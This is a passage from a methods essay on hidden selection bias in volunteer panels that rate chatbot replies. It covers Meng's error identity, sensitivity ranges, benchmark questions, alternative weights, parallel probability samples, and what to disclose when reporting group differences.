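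Ordinary recruitment rules could cause hidden selection. Rastogi and colleagues filled equal-sized cells by gender, age and ethnicity, but only with people who had agreed to see harmful content, had at least a technical or community college education and had a platform approval rate of 95 or above. If the people most upset by harmful images avoid these studies, and are more common in one ethnic group, the panel will misstate the difference between groups even though every cell is full.

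Attitudes to AI may matter too. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combines humans and AI. Those who said they were likely to join had a more positive attitude to AI than those who said they were unlikely to (3.63 against 3.13 on the study's scale). They were also more often men and leaned further to the right. They were no better or worse educated, so a quota for education would not have revealed the difference in attitudes. The panel was hypothetical, and people who actually join one might differ less, or more.

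### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample, however the people got into it. Let R be 1 for each adult on the panel and 0 for everyone else, and let G be 1 for each adult who objects and 0 for the others. The panel's average is the average of R × G over all adults, divided by the average of R, which is the sampled fraction f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

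$$\bar G_{\text{panel}} - \bar G_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between joining and objecting, and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts.

Suppose the country has 250 million adults, of whom 32% object, and the panel has 1,000 raters. Then f is 0.000004, the square root is about 500 and σ is 0.47. If ρ is 0.0002, the error is 500 × 0.0002 × 0.47, or 0.047. The panel's estimate would be 36.7%, which is 4.7 points too high.

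Even a correlation of 0.0002 means here that objectors are 23% more likely than others to be on the panel. Kawano and colleagues explain that random selection keeps the correlation close to zero by design. In a random sample of 1,000 from this population, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.00006, and the typical error would be 1.5 points. The 1,000 volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 100 would.

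Recruiting more volunteers in the same way wouldn't reduce the error. With 10,000 raters, objectors would still be 23% more likely to join and the error would still be 4.7 points, but the usual margin of error would shrink from 2.9 points to 0.9. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of US adults with a first Covid-19 vaccination by 17 points.

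Matching the sample to census data doesn't necessarily remove the correlation. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied the formula to a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The respondents were volunteers chosen to resemble people in the American Community Survey on traits such as gender and race. Before weighting, the survey's estimates of Donald Trump's vote share in each state were typically off by about 12 points, even among respondents with a confirmed vote, and were generally too low. The average correlation was about −0.003.

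The company can't use that −0.003 in its own calculation. Its panel samples a much smaller fraction of the population, so a correlation of that size would mean an error of 70 points, which is impossible when 32% of people object. Because the correlation depends on how much of the population is in the sample, a ratio such as "23% more likely to join" is a better figure to apply from one panel to another.

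To find the error in a difference between two groups, the company applies the formula to each group and subtracts one error from the other. If P has 50 million adults, a correlation of about 0.0007 within P and no correlation in Q would create a false 10-point difference.

The formula assumes that people's recorded answers are true, so it doesn't cover impostors or people who say yes to everything. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccination study, objects that the correlation leaves out errors other than selection and can't show whether a survey is fit for every purpose, such as tracking a trend. This objection also matters for rating panels, because a panel with a constant bias can still show whether a new version of a chatbot offends people more than the old one did.

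### Calculating a plausible range

Nobody can calculate ρ from the panel alone. Chooi cites work by Dominitz and Manski in which allowing for uncertainty about how nonrespondents lean raised a poll's error from the reported figure of about 3% to about 49%. A company needs some way to limit the possibilities, because it could conclude almost nothing without any assumptions about the people who stay away.

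Martinez, West and Andridge, writing in the International Association of Survey Statisticians' *The Survey Statistician* (2026), describe one. The researcher uses traits with known population averages to predict each rater's score, then compares the average prediction on the panel with the average prediction for the population. Let d be that gap in standard deviations, and r the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The estimated bias in the average rating, also in standard deviations, is

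$$\frac{\varphi + (1-\varphi)\,r}{\varphi\, r + (1-\varphi)} \times d$$

where φ is an assumption about why people join. At 0, joining depends only on the predicted score, so weighting could correct the bias. At 1, it depends only on the rating people would actually give. The data can't determine φ, so the researcher reports the whole range. If the gap d is 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation r | Bias if φ = 0 | Bias if φ = 0.5 | Bias if φ = 1 |
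|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

Martinez and colleagues recommend a correlation of at least 0.3 to 0.4, which is hard to reach with AI ratings. Gender explained about 0.3% of the variance in the toxicity ratings described earlier, a correlation of about 0.05, and the range in the bottom row of the table is too wide to be useful. The company would need better predictors, such as how often people use chatbots, and a probability survey that had measured those predictors in each group.

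Quotas can also make this test uninformative. If the company predicts ratings from age and sex and has already matched its panel on both, d is zero and the formula gives a bias of zero whatever φ is, even if hidden selection has biased the finding. The predictors have to include traits that the company didn't use as quotas. The company should also let φ differ between P and Q, because people in the two groups may join for different reasons.

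A simpler method is to compare a hypothetical missing trait with a known one. In the earlier panel with too many young P raters, correcting for age changed the difference by 6 points. An omitted trait would have to distort the result about 1.7 times as much as age did to account for all 10 points. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) develops such comparisons but does not set a threshold for a safe result. If the recorded traits have little to do with either ratings or joining the panel, even an omitted trait ten times as strong might be ordinary.

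### Questions with known answers

The company can add a few questions for which official statistics or a good probability survey already give the answers for P and Q as a whole. It should choose questions related to the ratings, then calculate how far the panel's figure is too high or too low in each group. Suppose 75% of the P raters use chatbots every week, compared with 60% of all P members, and the figures for Q are 45% and 40%. If weekly users object 20 points less often than other people, P's objection rate in the panel is about 3 points too low and Q's is 1 point too low. The true difference would then be about 2 points larger than the difference measured in the panel.

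These questions can reveal impostors, habitual yes-sayers and an unusual mix of people. They can't test a trait that the company has already used for weighting, because the weights force a match on that trait. A good result on one question also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs and colleagues, 2026) estimated hidden nonresponse bias in questions from a major American election survey, and the correction was substantial for a few attitudes and negligible for most.

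A company can also observe part of the selection as it happens. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) first surveyed 3,187 Prolific members about their attitudes to AI, then a week later invited them to a seemingly unrelated labelling task, which 1,230 of them (39%) completed. This design lets researchers check whether people who take the task have different attitudes from those who ignore it, but not how Prolific members differ from people who never joined.

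### Other weights and other suppliers

Recalculating the difference with several reasonable sets of weights takes little work. If it is 10 points with one set and 3 with another, the finding depends on a choice that the company needs to defend. If it stays near 10, the choice among those weights matters little, but all of them rely on the same volunteers and could share the same bias. For example, the second set of weights that Sen and Lahiri tried on Pew's opt-in samples was more accurate in only 6 of 18 comparisons by age or ethnic group. Trying several benchmarks is worthwhile mainly when official sources disagree about the mix within a group, since ordinary census errors change the result so little.

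Repeating a study with a second supplier can reveal problems specific to the first, such as a burst of fraud or an unusual way of recruiting. But agreement between suppliers is weaker evidence than it seems, because their samples can share the same errors. Sen and Lahiri's correction used the errors in two of the opt-in samples to adjust the third, and it worked as well as it did only because all three were wrong in similar ways. A company that had repeated its study on the second or third sample would have reproduced much of the first one's error and might have mistaken the matching results for confirmation.

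### A parallel probability sample

The most informative check is to have a probability sample judge the same replies. In Sen and Lahiri's tests, a random subsample of 500 people from a probability panel was more accurate than nearly 5,000 volunteers, but a subsample of 100 was less accurate. Correcting the volunteers' answers and combining them with those of the 500 reduced the mean squared error by a further 28%. When the probability sample had nearly 5,000 people, adding volunteers no longer helped.

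Checking a difference between groups takes more people. If the company adds 300 P members and 300 Q members from a probability panel, the difference between those two groups has a margin of error of 7.6 points. The difference between P and Q among the company's volunteers is also uncertain, so the margin of error for comparing the two differences is 9.6 points. The company would detect a 10-point gap in bias between the groups, enough to erase the whole finding, only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 1,200 people from each group, and a company that could afford a probability sample that large could mostly rely on it instead of the volunteers.

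The check needs fewer people if each person rates more replies. If everyone in both samples rates six replies, and the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.2 as before, about 150 people from each group are enough for the same 80% chance. This works for estimating the average difference over many replies, but not for judging a single reply.

Even if a probability panel and an opt-in panel give the same result, both could be wrong. Most people invited to probability panels never take part, and if they are the same sort of people who avoid opt-in panels, both samples will miss them. In a debate in *The Survey Statistician*, Changbao Wu argues that non-random samples are indispensable to the future of surveys, while Li-Chun Zhang argues that no adjustment is guaranteed to correct their selection problem. Wu also wants a few high-quality probability surveys to support the rest, so both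 would presumably favour checking an opt-in panel against a probability panel.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge the risk of hidden selection only if the company describes how it found its raters. A disclosure template based on the requirements of AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, calls for an explicit statement of whether a sample is probability-based or opt-in. AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. According to AAPOR's *Call for Comments*, which summarised the proposed changes, researchers should state what they did and didn't do, so that readers don't have to guess. They should also report how they recruited the sample, the number of human responses, the study's limitations, and what any AI did and how people supervised it.

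Since 2015, AAPOR has allowed researchers to publish margins of error for opt-in samples, but they must describe in detail the underlying model, how they checked its assumptions and how they calculated the figure (AAPOR, 2016). Alongside "±5.9 points", the company would therefore have to state that it calculated the figure as if the volunteers were a random sample of their groups, and say what evidence it has for that assumption.

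*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides a list of questions about data labeling, which survey standards weren't designed to cover. The questions cover the exact instructions, the subjective parts of the task, the platform and the reasons for choosing it, the pay, and any demographic traits used to select raters. They also cover whether the communities that a model will affect are represented among the raters, how raters disagreed, and how individual answers became final labels. Díaz and colleagues warn that publishing demographic details can make raters identifiable, so a company may have to merge small cells in the data it releases.

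For a panel that compares groups, the company should also report the number of raters and ratings in each group, the filters it applied before the quotas, the benchmark and its year, and the results with and without weights. It should state how large a bias would erase the finding and give the result of every check, including those that went badly. An honest description of the sample can be brief. For example, *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, reports that its participants all came from Prolific, were active internet users, and chose the task themselves for hourly pay.

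### Three ways to word one finding

Suppose P and Q are two groups of Americans. The company could write, "In a study representative of US adults, members of P were more likely than members of Q to find the chatbot's replies unacceptable." Most readers would take this to mean that the raters' opinions match the country's. The company hasn't shown this, because it has matched only a few traits. Its panel also has equal numbers from P and Q, so it isn't proportional to the population.

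A more careful version would be "In a panel matched to census figures for age within each group, 40% of P and 30% of Q found the replies unacceptable (margin of error on the difference: 5.9 points)." The numbers are all correct, but the sentence doesn't mention that the raters volunteered. It also replaces "40% of the P raters" with "40% of P", and a reader would probably assume that the margin covers every important source of error.

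The design supports a claim more like this: "We recruited 1,000 paid volunteers from one online panel, 500 from each group, and matched their ages to census figures for that group. Of these raters, 40% in P and 30% in Q found this set of replies unacceptable. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of 5.9 points if volunteers judge replies as other people of their group and age would. The difference would disappear if selection had raised P's figure by 10 points more than Q's." The company should then report the difference and margin of error from a parallel probability sample, or say that it hasn't run one.
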